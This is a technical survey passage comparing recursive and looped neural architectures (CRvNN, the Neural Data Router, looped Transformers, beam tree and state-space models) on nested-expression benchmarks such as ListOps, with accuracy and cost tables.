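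In each round, a small network computes cᵢ, the probability that the vector at position i should merge into its nearest surviving neighbour on the right. The merged vector, or parent, replaces the right child. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1 and the network makes the right choices, `[MAX 2 [MIN 7 5 ] ]` takes five rounds. In the table, "MAX: 2" means a MAX list whose highest number so far is 2, and a dash marks a deleted position.

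| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `[MAX` | 2 | `[MIN` | 7 | 5 | `]` | `]` |
| 1 | – | MAX: 2 | – | MIN: 7 | 5 | `]` | `]` |
| 2 | – | MAX: 2 | – | – | MIN: 5 | `]` | `]` |
| 3 | – | MAX: 2 | – | – | – | 5 | `]` |
| 4 | – | – | – | – | – | MAX: 5 | `]` |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 5 |

The network makes two merges in the first round. In the fourth, it merges positions 2 and 6 because nothing survives between them.

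In practice the probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so a position may be only partly deleted. The probability that j is the nearest surviving position to the left of i is

Aᵢⱼ = eⱼ ∏ (1 − eₖ), for every position k between j and i

If the position directly to the left has an existence probability of 0.1 and the one before it 0.9, their weights are 0.1 and 0.81. The network retrieves a mixture of their vectors in these proportions.

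This has the same form as geometric attention, with existence probabilities in place of match probabilities, but Ray Chowdhury and Caragea mostly used a different rule in 2021. That rule moves outward from position i and gives each position a weight equal to its existence probability, until the weights add up to 1. The product formula did slightly worse on logical formulas. The two rules are equivalent when every existence probability is 0 or 1 but can differ otherwise, so how closely CRvNN matches the Router depends partly on which rule it uses.

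Two neighbouring positions shouldn't both merge to the right in the same round, because the first vector would arrive at a position that was itself disappearing. CRvNN discourages this by making neighbours compete. Each position has a score uᵢ, and

cᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(u_left) + exp(u_right) + 1)

where "left" and "right" are the nearest surviving neighbours. Without this competition, average accuracy on ListOps fell from 99.6% to 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.3 points between runs. Accuracy on logical formulas hardly changed. The gated recursive cell mattered more: with an LSTM cell in its place, CRvNN got only 71.2% on ListOps.

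The last position has no right neighbour, so CRvNN fixes its existence probability at 1. The network stops once every other existence probability is below a small threshold. Ideally, it needs one round for each level of the tree it has found.

### The equations side by side

For both designs, the table uses h for a position's current vector and x for what that position retrieves. The Router uses several attention heads, but the table shows only one.

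| | Neural Data Router | CRvNN |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate probability | Pᵢⱼ = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) | eⱼ |
| Attention | Aᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ ∏ (1 − Pᵢₖ), on both sides | Aᵢⱼ = eⱼ ∏ (1 − eₖ), on the left only |
| Retrieve | xᵢ = LN(W Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ + hᵢ) | xᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼhⱼ |
| Compose | hᵢ ← gᵢ ⊙ uᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) ⊙ hᵢ | hᵢ ← Lᵢ cell(xᵢ, hᵢ) + (1 − Lᵢ) hᵢ |
| Delete | nothing | eᵢ ← eᵢ(1 − cᵢ) |

W is a learned matrix, and Lᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼcⱼ is the probability that the left neighbour merges into position i. This probability is a single number, while the Router's gate has a separate value for every entry of the vector.

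The Router compares queries with keys, so different heads can retrieve different tokens for the same position. CRvNN always retrieves the left neighbour, regardless of its content. Its content-dependent decisions come from the network that computes cᵢ.

CRvNN deletes positions permanently because existence probabilities never rise. The Router keeps every position and has to learn to ignore the ones it has finished with. In `[MAX 2 [MIN 7 5 ] 4 ]`, the nearest operator to the left of 4 is MIN, but 4 belongs to MAX. The Router therefore has to change MIN's vector so that it no longer matches, or use another cue such as the closing bracket. CRvNN has already deleted MIN and its arguments by the time it processes 4.

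CRvNN also uses the existence probabilities to determine when to stop, whereas the Router runs for a number of steps that its user sets. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2024) describes the Router's gate as an implicit way of halting, since closed gates leave the vectors unchanged for the remaining steps. The user still has to estimate how many steps the hardest input needs.

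CRvNN merges only surviving neighbours, so the only structures it can approximate are trees without crossing links. The Router, by contrast, could connect "what" directly to "found" in "What did Emma say that the cat found?", and several positions could use the same result.

### The 2024 comparison

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea compared the designs in 2024 on the same ListOps and logical inference tests they used for the plain Transformer. The Router trained with 20 layers on ListOps and 15 on logical inference. The table gives the median accuracy of three runs, with 24 and 48 Router layers in the ListOps tests and 15 and 30 in the logical inference test.

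| Test | Router | Router, twice the layers | CRvNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 8–10 | 95.1% | 91.25% | 100% |
| 200–300 tokens | 33.25% | 28.6% | 99.9% |
| 500–600 tokens | 25.6% | 15.95% | 99.8% |
| 900–1,000 tokens | 18.2% | 13.8% | 99.4% |
| 10 arguments | 67.75% | 73.1% | 67.1% |
| 15 arguments | 55.55% | 61.19% | 46.05% |
| Long Range Arena | 44.3% | 46.1% | 66.35% |
| 12 logical operators | 73.85% | 72.57% | 92.15% |

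The Router handled expressions slightly deeper than its training data with little trouble, as it had in Csordás and colleagues' own tests. It did much worse on longer expressions, and running more layers made those results worse still. Csordás and colleagues had reported no loss when they used 20 layers in training and 24 in testing, but that was a much smaller increase.

The choice of settings may have favoured CRvNN. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea had already used its settings on a smaller version of the same ListOps data, while the Router's came from experiments with at most 50 tokens. But the 81-point gap on the longest expressions is probably too large for the settings alone to explain. CRvNN had also generalised better than it did here with about a tenth of the data.

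Permanent deletion may explain part of the gap. In a long expression, hundreds of tokens can separate an operator from its last argument. Suppose geometric attention gives each token in between a 1% chance of matching. A perfect match beyond 40 such tokens still gets 67% of the weight, but one beyond 900 gets about 0.01%. For a version of this attention that only looks back, *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) proves an upper bound on the error relative to exact nearest-match lookup, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens. CRvNN avoids the problem when it deletes a finished inner list, because the remaining parts become neighbours. The 2024 comparison doesn't test this explanation. A test would require a Router with deletion or a CRvNN without it.

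### Does the stronger bias cost flexibility?

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea think CRvNN's restrictions help it generalise but may hold it back on more complex tasks when more data is available. Its scores on long expressions support the claim that the restrictions help, but the evidence that they hold it back is weaker.

The Router did better than CRvNN only when operators took more arguments. With ten arguments and the standard number of layers, its lead was less than one point, and with 15 arguments it was 9.5 points. CRvNN's lower score may come from the trees it finds or from how its cell processes mixtures of vectors. It doesn't show that following a tree makes longer lists harder, because in the 2023 experiments a recursive network given the correct trees got 79% of expressions with 15 arguments right. That is more than the Router got here, even though the Router had far more training data.

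Testing the drawback would require tasks with crossing links or results that several operations share, and ListOps and the logical formulas have neither. On English, CRvNN was compared with other tree networks, and its results were mixed. It scored 88.3% at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, below Ordered Memory's 90.4%. At judging whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 72.9%, above the 70.7% of Havrylov and colleagues' network. A CRvNN restricted to balanced trees scored 71.5%, so letting the network find its own trees helped only slightly.

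### New combinations and other nested tasks

The Router handled longer chains of functions but often failed to combine functions in new ways. In *CTL++*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) divided the functions into two groups. In one experiment, the training chains alternated between the groups, and each test chain used functions from only one group. The Router got 34% right, compared with 21% for an ordinary Transformer with shared layers and 95% for an LSTM that reads in both directions. When they swapped the training and test patterns, the Router averaged 75%, but only 8 of its 25 runs scored above 95%.

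Csordás and colleagues examined a run that had failed in the second experiment. The Router had learned two vectors for the same symbol, one for each group of functions that could produce it. Functions in one group had never received the other group's vector in training, so they couldn't process it correctly. In successful runs, each symbol had a single representation. Geometric attention and gates control where a result goes, but they don't ensure that the next operation can use it.

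After training on logical formulas without certain patterns of *and*, *or* and *not*, CRvNN averaged 99%, 98% and 92% on three increasingly difficult tests of new combinations. These figures can't be compared with the Router's because the tasks are too different.

In *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems*, Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2025) tested the Router on logic, ListOps, arithmetic and algebra after training it on formulas with one to three levels of nesting. On deeper formulas, its accuracy fell much more sharply than that of their own system, which repeatedly finds innermost operations, solves them and replaces them with their results. Like CRvNN, this system removes finished parts, but it removes them completely and follows a procedure that people designed in advance. Its training data also included partly solved formulas, while the Router's contained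 only the original formulas and their answers. The result therefore shows that the Router is limited when trained on shallow formulas, but it isn't an equal test of the two designs.

### Nearest-match attention in larger language models

The Router reads a whole input at once and doesn't generate text. In *Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention*, Tan, Courville and colleagues (2024) used almost the same attention formula in language models, where each token attends only to earlier ones. They imagine the total attention as a stick, of which the nearest token gets a share, the next nearest gets a share of what remains, and so on. They replaced only the attention, so their models lack the Router's copy gate.

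In one task, variables repeatedly get new values, and the model has to recall the latest. A two-layer model with stick-breaking attention handled 192 variables, while one with softmax attention and rotary positions handled 128. When a variable had been given several values, a smaller softmax model sometimes attended to an old value.

The advantage was smaller on general language tests. With three billion parameters, the stick-breaking model averaged 64.1% over eight tests, compared with 63.3% for the softmax model. A smaller stick-breaking model, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, continued to predict text better as its context grew to 16,384 tokens. In a speed test with about a billion parameters, stick-breaking attention processed 29% fewer training tokens per day than softmax attention.

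## Repeating the same layer: looped Transformers and when to stop

The Neural Data Router is one of many looped Transformers, which apply the same layer, or the same block of layers, repeatedly. Sharing weights makes every learned operation available on every pass. It also lets the model run more passes without adding parameters, so a model trained with eight passes can run for 20 at test time.

But nothing ensures that the extra passes help. If a model always trains with eight passes and learns only from its final answer, the first seven can do anything that lets the eighth produce the right output. A ninth pass might preserve that answer or overwrite it. For example, extra passes made the Router less accurate on long ListOps expressions.

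### The Universal Transformer and its halting rule

The Universal Transformer (Dehghani et al., 2019) is an early example of this design. It uses a form of dynamic halting, so the number of steps depends on the input. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea describe a later version of the rule. After each pass, a small network computes a halting probability for every position from that position's vector. Suppose a position's probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 on the first three passes. It then halts on the first pass with probability 0.1, on the second with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and on the third with 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Its output is the average of its vectors from the three passes, weighted by these results, with the remaining 0.09 added to the latest vector's weight. Once the total probability that it has halted exceeds a threshold, the position stops changing, and the model stops when every position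 has halted. A penalty in the training loss discourages late halting.

This rule works poorly for nested expressions because halting is permanent. In MAX(1, 3, SUM(4, 5, MIN(9, 7)), 4), the position of MAX needs the result of SUM. If that position halts too early, it can never use the result. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea therefore built a version whose gates, like the Router's, can pause a vector without halting it permanently. This version also makes a single halting decision for the whole input, based on the average vector before and after a pass.

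The models were trained on ListOps expressions of at most 100 tokens and on logical formulas with at most six operators. The table gives mean accuracy over three runs.

| Model | ListOps, original test set | 200–300 tokens | 900–1,000 tokens | 7 logical operators | 12 logical operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.0% | 15.6% | 9.6% | 90.9% | 53.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 65.8% | 14.1% | 10.0% | 76.7% | 46.6% |
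| Gated version | 83.2% | 17.6% | 10.5% | 96.4% | 52.0% |
| Chunked Transformer | 58.3% | 37.7% | 25.0% | 76.7% | 49.8% |

The gated version did best on the original ListOps test but almost as badly as the others on long expressions. The chunked Transformer, which reads the input in pieces and carries a fixed-size memory between them, did worse on the original test but better on long expressions. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea suggest that attention over all the tokens of a long input adds noise, which more passes wouldn't remove. Looped models can do better on the logical formulas. The Sparse Universal Transformer, a 2023 version that chooses among several sub-networks for each token, scored 81% on formulas with 12 operators.

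Learned halting may also fail to adapt to the difficulty of the problem. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) trained models to decide whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another, using paths of up to five edges. The Universal Transformer took about three passes at the two nodes when the path had one edge, and only about 4.5 when it had eight to 12. Its accuracy was at chance on paths of eight or more edges. The penalty for late halting encourages the model to stop early, even on longer paths.

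### Input, number of passes and gates

Looped models from 2025 and 2026 differ in what goes into each pass. If *h* is the current state, *e* the original token vectors and B the shared block, some models compute

h ← B(h + e)

and others compute

h ← B(h)

Feeding the input in again keeps the original tokens available, even if earlier passes have changed their vectors.

Another choice is how many passes to use in training. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* ties the number to input length, so longer inputs get more passes. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* samples the number independently of length, and the user chooses it at test time.

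Chen also samples the number of passes and adds a gate that initially keeps about 88% of the old state on each pass. The gate gives the training signal a direct route back through the loop. At the initial setting, about 13% of the signal would remain after 16 passes along that route.

Chen tested this design on nested Boolean expressions such as `!((T&F)|(!(T|F)))`, where `!` means NOT, `&` means AND and `|` means OR. Chen trained the model on expressions nested one to eight levels deep, using 4 to 16 passes. With enough passes, it got more than 90% right at depth 14, and running it for up to 24 passes didn't reduce its accuracy. Guessing would get 50% right, and a model can answer some deep expressions without evaluating every level.

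The comparison with other models makes it doubtful that looping explains this result:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy beyond the training depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a fixed number of layers | 6.4 million | 97% |
| Chen's looped model | 1.0 million | 95% |
| The same without gate or initial scaling | 0.9 million | 97% |
| Universal Transformer | 0.9 million | 91% |

Here looping saved parameters but didn't improve depth generalisation. It did help on the graph task, where Chen's model handled paths of up to eight edges after training on five. The ordinary Transformer got 77% right at six edges and was at chance by eight. However, the graph models could attend only along edges, so Chen had built the relevant structure into the attention.

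### A looped model that counts brackets

Ito and colleagues built much more structure into their looped Transformer. On each pass, it evaluates all the most deeply nested operations in parallel and replaces them with their results. The version for Boolean logic has only 280 parameters.

To parse ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), the model first counts brackets from the left, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. It then counts from the right with the signs reversed. Each token's depth is the higher of its two counts.

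| Token | ( | ( | 1 | OR | 0 | ) | AND | ( | NOT | 0 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| From the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Higher count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The tokens with the highest value, 2, form two unbroken groups, `(1 OR 0)` and `(NOT 0)`. The model numbers these groups so that it can apply attention within each one separately.

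Each token's vector has a single 1 that marks its type. Within a group, attention adds the vectors of the operator and its arguments at the operator's position. For 1 OR 0, the sum represents one 1 token, one 0 token and one OR token. The feed-forward network then uses a lookup table to turn each sum into a result. Boolean logic needs only eight entries, three each for AND and OR and two for NOT, because the order of the arguments doesn't matter.

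Both operations return 1 here. Each result replaces its operator, the other tokens in the group become blank, and a gate preserves everything outside the groups:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ( | ( | 1 | OR | 0 | ) | AND | ( | NOT | 0 | ) | ) |
| After pass 1 | ( | – | – | 1 | – | – | AND | – | 1 | – | – | ) |
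| After pass 2 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |

The second pass evaluates (1 AND 1). No brackets remain after that, so the model stops with the answer 1. It always takes as many passes as the expression has levels. Ito and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, this procedure is correct for every fully bracketed Boolean expression.

They then tested whether training could find such weights from a random start. Training had to find which tokens raise or lower the depth count, which tokens attention should combine, and what the lookup table should contain. The training expressions had only one or two levels. Training succeeded in all ten runs on arithmetic modulo 10 and in nine of ten runs each on Boolean logic and ListOps. The successful models got all 100 test expressions right at each depth from 3 to 30. The longest ListOps expression had 41,389 tokens.

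Ordinary looped Transformers failed at depths just beyond those in training, although the researchers specified how many passes to run. The table shows accuracy on ListOps, where guessing would score 10%.

| Model | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and colleagues' model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Looped Transformer, learned positions | 98% | 37% | 12% | 7% |
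| Looped Transformer, rotary positions | 100% | 43% | 15% | 8% |
| Looped Transformer, FIRE positions | 97% | 38% | 20% | 12% |
| CRvNN | 96% | 67% | 30% | 17% |

Each row for an ordinary looped Transformer comes from a single run, because only one in five learned the training depths in the time allowed. CRvNN's figures are averages of five runs. Its accuracy fell from 67% at depth 3 to 17% at depth 10, even though it had about 118 times as many parameters as the ListOps version of Ito and colleagues' model. In the 2024 comparison, CRvNN scored 100% on expressions with eight to ten levels after training on a million expressions with up to six. So it can handle this much nesting, but training on two levels wasn't enough for it to learn how.

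### What the design supplies

Ito and colleagues' model didn't have to infer the tree, because every operation has its own brackets. The model is also designed to work on the deepest groups first and to stop when no brackets remain. During training, the target output had the answer at the outermost operator's position and blanks everywhere else. For ListOps, the researchers inserted a blank after each closing bracket to keep neighbouring lists apart.

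The experiment therefore shows that training on very shallow examples can complete a correct recursive procedure when most of it is already in place, but not that a looped Transformer will find the procedure on its own. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that removing the brackets would create a different problem, in which the model has to infer the structure, as it would in English.

The lookup table also limits the model. Since attention adds up the arguments without recording their order, the model couldn't distinguish 5 − 3 from 3 − 5. The ListOps experiments allowed at most three arguments per operator, so they didn't test whether the model could handle more arguments than it saw in training. If order doesn't matter, three digits have 220 possible combinations, but 15 digits have more than 1.3 million, which would be impractical to learn separately.

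### Why extra passes stop helping

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined what happens inside looped models with less built-in structure. They compared two models. One receives the input again on each pass and ties the number of passes to the input's length, while the other does neither. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either choice.

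In the main task, the input gives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, such as from a person to their employer and then to the employer's city. The two models trained on up to 11 relations and learned different procedures. The model with length-tied passes kept the current entity at the last token and selected the next relation on each pass. The other model stored each new entity at the position of the relation that led to it, so its results moved along the input. Both procedures worked somewhat beyond the training length, then became unreliable.

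In the first model, the stored entity deteriorated. On inputs of 30 tokens, the model got 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. Replacing the vector at the input's last token with the corresponding vector from the same problem cut to 20 tokens raised accuracy on these steps to 83.6%. The internal signal that indicates whether the model has already used a relation also weakened, from about 28 at position 15 to 9.1 at position 23.

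In the second model, a vector could still identify its entity correctly but no longer be in a form that the shared block could use. After several extra passes, the researchers could still read one early entity from its vector in 96.9% of cases, but the model's score for the next step had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a fixed vector, based on the average difference between new and old states, raised the score to 0.698.

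Neither model reliably recovered from mistakes, so errors accumulated over long chains, and the error rate per step also rose with length.

Liang and colleagues also found that models can generalise without following every step. In another task, each step multiplies a running value by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 50, two consecutive steps that multiply by 10 always give 11, whatever the starting value, so a model can ignore everything before them. A prime modulus, such as 19, doesn't allow this kind of shortcut. The model with length-tied passes generalised for all five composite moduli tested but only one of the three primes.

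### When more passes create false answers

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out how long extra passes remain useful in a simplified model. The task is to find which nodes of a graph are connected. Each pass triples the distance over which information has spread, and the state after *t* passes is

Hₜ = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) · (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

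The matrix P spreads information one step along the graph's edges. All entries of E are equal, so E on its own would make every pair of nodes look connected. The model learns γ during training. If γ is 1, the formula reduces to P^(3ᵗ), and more passes spread the information further. But if the model trains with too few passes to spread information fully across the training graphs, it learns a γ slightly below 1, because this reduces the remaining error.

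Further passes then move the state towards E. If the factor in front of the bracket is 0.95 after three passes, it will be about 0.24 after six and 0.01 after seven, and the model starts to predict connections that don't exist. In one experiment, a model trained with three passes on paths of four nodes found all the connections in paths of 16 nodes when it ran for six passes, but failed with fewer or more.

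More training passes bring γ closer to 1 and widen the useful range, but they can also make training stall. From one starting point, models trained with up to four passes learned well, while those trained with six or eight barely improved. The model has no softmax or feed-forward network, and the proof assumes unlimited training data, so these exact limits don't apply to ordinary looped Transformers.

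### Matching each pass to a step

A remedy is to specify what each pass should achieve. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PAR* for tasks where a model must track objects through a list of moves. They train the prediction after pass *k* to match the state after the first *k* moves. They also rescale each token's vector after every pass to its size after the first pass, since small changes in size can build up over hundreds of passes.

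The researchers modified a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters so that its middle eight layers form a loop. After training on up to 32 swaps among five boxes, the model correctly located all five objects in an average of 95.5% of sequences with 512 swaps, over six runs. The best earlier looped model scored 55.7%.

A smaller test, with at most 16 moves in training and 256 in testing, shows that both changes were necessary. The model had to name the contents of one box, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. Where several figures are listed together, they come from separate runs.

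| Training target | Rescaling | Accuracy at 256 moves |
|---|---|---|
| State after *k* moves on pass *k* | yes | 100%, 100%, 99% |
| State after *k* moves on pass *k* | no | 20% |
| Final answer, on the last pass only | yes | 26%, 19%, 36% |
| Final answer, on the last pass only | no | 15% |
| Final answer, on every pass | yes | 21%, 21% |

Chen's graph experiments also suggest that training models to give the final answer on every pass hurts performance. After a single pass, models trained this way got about 65% of questions about 12-edge paths right, although information could have travelled only one edge. They had probably learned to guess from features such as the number of edges at the starting node. On 10-edge paths they stayed at chance however many passes they ran, while models trained only on the answer after the last pass scored 84%.

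If training data don't include intermediate states, Wang and colleagues use the model's own answers to the first *k* moves as targets. This version still got 85% right at 256 moves. It requires the beginning of each problem to be a complete shorter problem, which is true of a list of moves but not of a nested expression cut off partway through.

The model also has to stop at the right time, because its accuracy falls to almost zero within a few passes after it finishes a long sequence. Wang and colleagues train its existing output layer to predict whether the calculation is complete. To avoid stopping on a brief false signal, the model runs until this prediction is positive on at least six of eight consecutive passes, then returns the answer from the first of them. This gave 92.9% accuracy at 512 swaps, compared with 93.2% when the same models were given the exact number of passes.

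The method is less reliable in larger models. Models with seven billion parameters averaged 80.7% accuracy at 256 moves, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. The method also helped little with graph paths, where models reached only 2.6 times the training length. A graph search can spread in many directions at once, so there is no single correct state for each pass. Wang and colleagues didn't test nested expressions. Based on Ito and colleagues' procedure, a natural target for those would be the expression that remains after *k* rounds of evaluation, but the training data would have to include it.

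### A model that stops when nothing changes

Wei's cellular automaton for recognising legal arithmetic expressions applies the same local rule repeatedly. It has a square grid with one row and one column for each token. At every step, the cell in row *i* and column *j* receives the vectors of tokens *i* and *j* and combines them with its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The output of the corner cell that links the first token to the last indicates whether the expression is legal. The automaton stops when no value changes by more than 0.01, or when it reaches a fixed maximum number of steps.

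Running the automaton for extra steps seems to do little harm. When Wei added noise to the grid or reset it to zero partway through, the automaton still returned to the right answer every time. After training, the grid partly resembled a CYK chart, with a correlation of about 0.71.

This stability gave the automaton a reliable way to stop, but didn't help it generalise to deeper nesting, because the rule it had learned didn't cover nesting. Like Wei's Transformer, it handled very long flat sequences but failed on pure nesting from depth 2. With more nested training examples, it handled pure nesting to depth 10 and expressions that combined nesting with greater length to depth 7, but became less accurate on long flat sequences.

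### Looping in large language models

Developers of large language models have used loops mainly to get more computation from a given number of parameters. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that running a model N times on each training input multiplies training computation by about N. It argues that a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and 32 passes should therefore be compared with an ordinary model of 112 billion parameters. In such comparisons, adding parameters has usually worked better than adding passes.

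Loopie has 20 billion parameters and runs each layer twice before moving to the next. Its developers report that it outperforms an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model with about the same training time, although Loopie performs roughly 42% more computation. It always runs each layer exactly twice, so it can't take more steps when the input is more deeply nested.

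## What recursion costs, and attempts to make it cheaper

Loopie and other looped Transformers process all the tokens of an input together on each pass. A network that builds a tree by merging neighbours has to do most of its work in sequence, because each merge changes which pairs are available for the next. An expression of 1,000 tokens takes 999 merges, one after another.

Early versions also ran the recursive cell far more often than the final tree required. In the Gumbel-Tree and Beam Tree networks, a pair's score depends on its parent vector, so the network must run the cell on every neighbouring pair before choosing one. With 1,000 tokens, that means 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 runs for one tree, of which only 999 contribute to the answer. A network that keeps five partial trees does this for each of them.

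The network can run the cell on all pairs in parallel, so the wasted work increases memory use more than running time. Training increases memory use further because computing the gradients requires storing the results of every merge.

### A smaller function for scoring pairs

In *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea separated scoring from merging. A small network with 64 hidden units scores each pair directly from the two children, and the heavy cell runs only to merge the chosen pair. For 1,000 tokens, this reduces the number of cell runs from 499,500 to 999 per partial tree.

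They also gave the scorer only the first 64 entries of each child's vector. Choosing a merge usually takes less information than carrying it out. In arithmetic, for example, the choice depends on whether a token is a number, but not on which number it is. Since the scores depend only on these 64 entries, the network learns to store the information needed for choosing merges there. The vectors can then be much longer without using much more memory. With 512 entries per vector, the network needed 3.13 GB for expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens, compared with 21.02 GB when the scorer used the whole vectors.

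The table gives the time and peak memory for 100 ListOps expressions, processed one at a time on the same type of graphics card. The networks used their normal ListOps settings.

| Network | Time, 900–1,000 tokens | Memory, 900–1,000 tokens | Time, 1,500–2,000 tokens | Memory, 1,500–2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 1.3 min | 0.03 GB | 2.5 min | 0.04 GB |
| Balanced tree | 0.03 min | 0.02 GB | 0.03 min | 0.04 GB |
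| Gumbel-Tree | 3.5 min | 5.45 GB | 7.1 min | 21.76 GB |
| Ordered Memory | 38.2 min | 0.35 GB | 76.6 min | 0.68 GB |
| CRvNN | 8.0 min | 42.79 GB | – | out of memory |
| Beam Tree | 5.1 min | 27.27 GB | – | out of memory |
| Beam Tree with OneSoft | 7.1 min | 42.95 GB | – | out of memory |
| Efficient Beam Tree | 5.5 min | 2.78 GB | 10.5 min | 10.97 GB |

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea put the saving at 10 to 16 times, depending on which Beam Tree version they compared. The change did not reduce accuracy on ListOps. The efficient version got 99.5% of the expressions with 900 to 1,000 tokens right, compared with 97.2% for Beam Tree with OneSoft.

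The efficient version isn't faster, though, because it still makes all its merges in order. Its memory use still grows much faster than the input length. The expressions in the last two columns are less than twice as long as the others, but they need about four times as much memory.

Ordered Memory has the opposite problem, since it needs very little memory but takes about seven times as long as the efficient Beam Tree. CRvNN's figures may be higher than necessary because Ray Chowdhury and Caragea turned off its stopping rule. They did this because the model had learned to stop too early when it had little training data.

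### Beam search inside a balanced tree

A balanced tree needs only ten rounds of merges for 1,000 tokens, and the network in the table processed 100 long expressions in about two seconds. But the network uses a fixed tree, so it merges tokens without regard to the order of operations.

*Recursion in Recursion* is a compromise between the two designs. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea cut the input into chunks of 30 vectors and ran an efficient Beam Tree network inside each chunk, reducing it to one vector. The chunks don't depend on each other, so the network can process them in parallel. It then cuts the resulting vectors into chunks again and repeats this until one vector is left. For 1,000 tokens, this takes three rounds:

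| Round | Vectors at the start | Chunks | Vectors at the end | Merges in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 34 | 34 | 29 |
| 2 | 34 | 2 | 2 | 29 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The longest series of sequential merges is therefore 59 instead of 999. The network still makes 999 merges for each tree, but it does most of them in parallel, in different chunks. For *n* tokens and a chunk size of *k*, the number of sequential merges grows roughly as *k* logₖ *n*. With a chunk size of 2, the network merges tokens in a balanced tree, and with a chunk as long as the input, it is an ordinary Beam Tree network.

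The chunk boundaries don't follow the structure of the expression. If they split MAX(1, 2, 3, 4) into `MAX(1`, `2, 3, 4` and `)`, nothing in the middle chunk indicates which operation applies to its numbers. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea therefore added a layer that first passes information along the whole input. Without it, accuracy on expressions with ten arguments per operator fell from 74.9% to 63.95%, though accuracy on the longest expressions didn't fall.

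Choosing which partial trees to combine is also difficult, because each chunk returns several. With seven per chunk, 34 chunks allow more than 10²⁸ combinations. The simplest solution is to join the best tree from every chunk, then the second best from every chunk, and so on, but this excludes most good combinations. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea instead drew trees at random from each chunk, favouring those with higher scores, and always kept the combination of the best trees. This raised accuracy on expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens from 68.8% to 97.1%.

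On expressions of that length, the network needed 0.23 GB and 0.3 minutes in the speed test, about a twelfth of the memory and an eighteenth of the time that the efficient Beam Tree needed. But the 97.1% accuracy came from a different setup, in which Ray Chowdhury and Caragea removed the chunks after training and ran the full beam search over the whole expression. With the chunks in place, accuracy was only 36.9%.

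So on ListOps, chunks reduce the computing resources needed to train the network, but not those needed to use it accurately afterwards. The trained network can work without chunks because some training expressions have at most 30 tokens and fit into one chunk. On these, it learns the ordinary tree search, which it can then apply to longer inputs. Smaller chunks make this harder. With a chunk size of 10, accuracy on the longest expressions was 39.9% even after the chunks were removed.

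The more efficient training also made the network worse at handling more arguments per operator. With 15 arguments, it got 49.55% right, compared with 79% for the efficient Beam Tree. On logical formulas with 12 operators, the two were about equal, at 93%.

The network can still use chunks when a task depends less on structure. In a test of classifying film reviews, the trained network took about seven minutes to run with chunks and about six hours without them, and accuracy was about the same.

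### State-space models

State-space models are a faster kind of recurrent network. They update their state with a linear function:

sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

Here xₜ is the input at step *t*, sₜ is the state after it, and A and B are matrices. Two steps together give

sₜ = A² sₜ₋₂ + AB xₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

which is again a linear function of an earlier state. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, along a balanced tree, and get exactly the same result as it would from left to right. The model applies non-linear functions only between its layers. Like a Transformer, it has a fixed number of these layers, however long or deeply nested the input is.

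Ray Chowdhury and Caragea compared two such models with their own. S4D is a pure state-space model, while MEGA combines a simple state-space model with attention. The first three tests come from the Long Range Arena, in which models read film reviews and pairs of documents one character at a time. The last column shows results for models trained on ListOps expressions of at most 100 tokens.

| Model | Film reviews | Document pairs | ListOps, long training examples | ListOps, 900–1,000 tokens |
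|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 88.18% | 91.17% | 59.3% | 14.7% |
| MEGA | 90.43% | 91.25% | 63.14% | 24.7% |
| Balanced tree | 85.69% | 90.78% | 55.15% | 31.5% |
| Recursion in Recursion | 87.97% | 88.99% | 59.0% | 97.1% |

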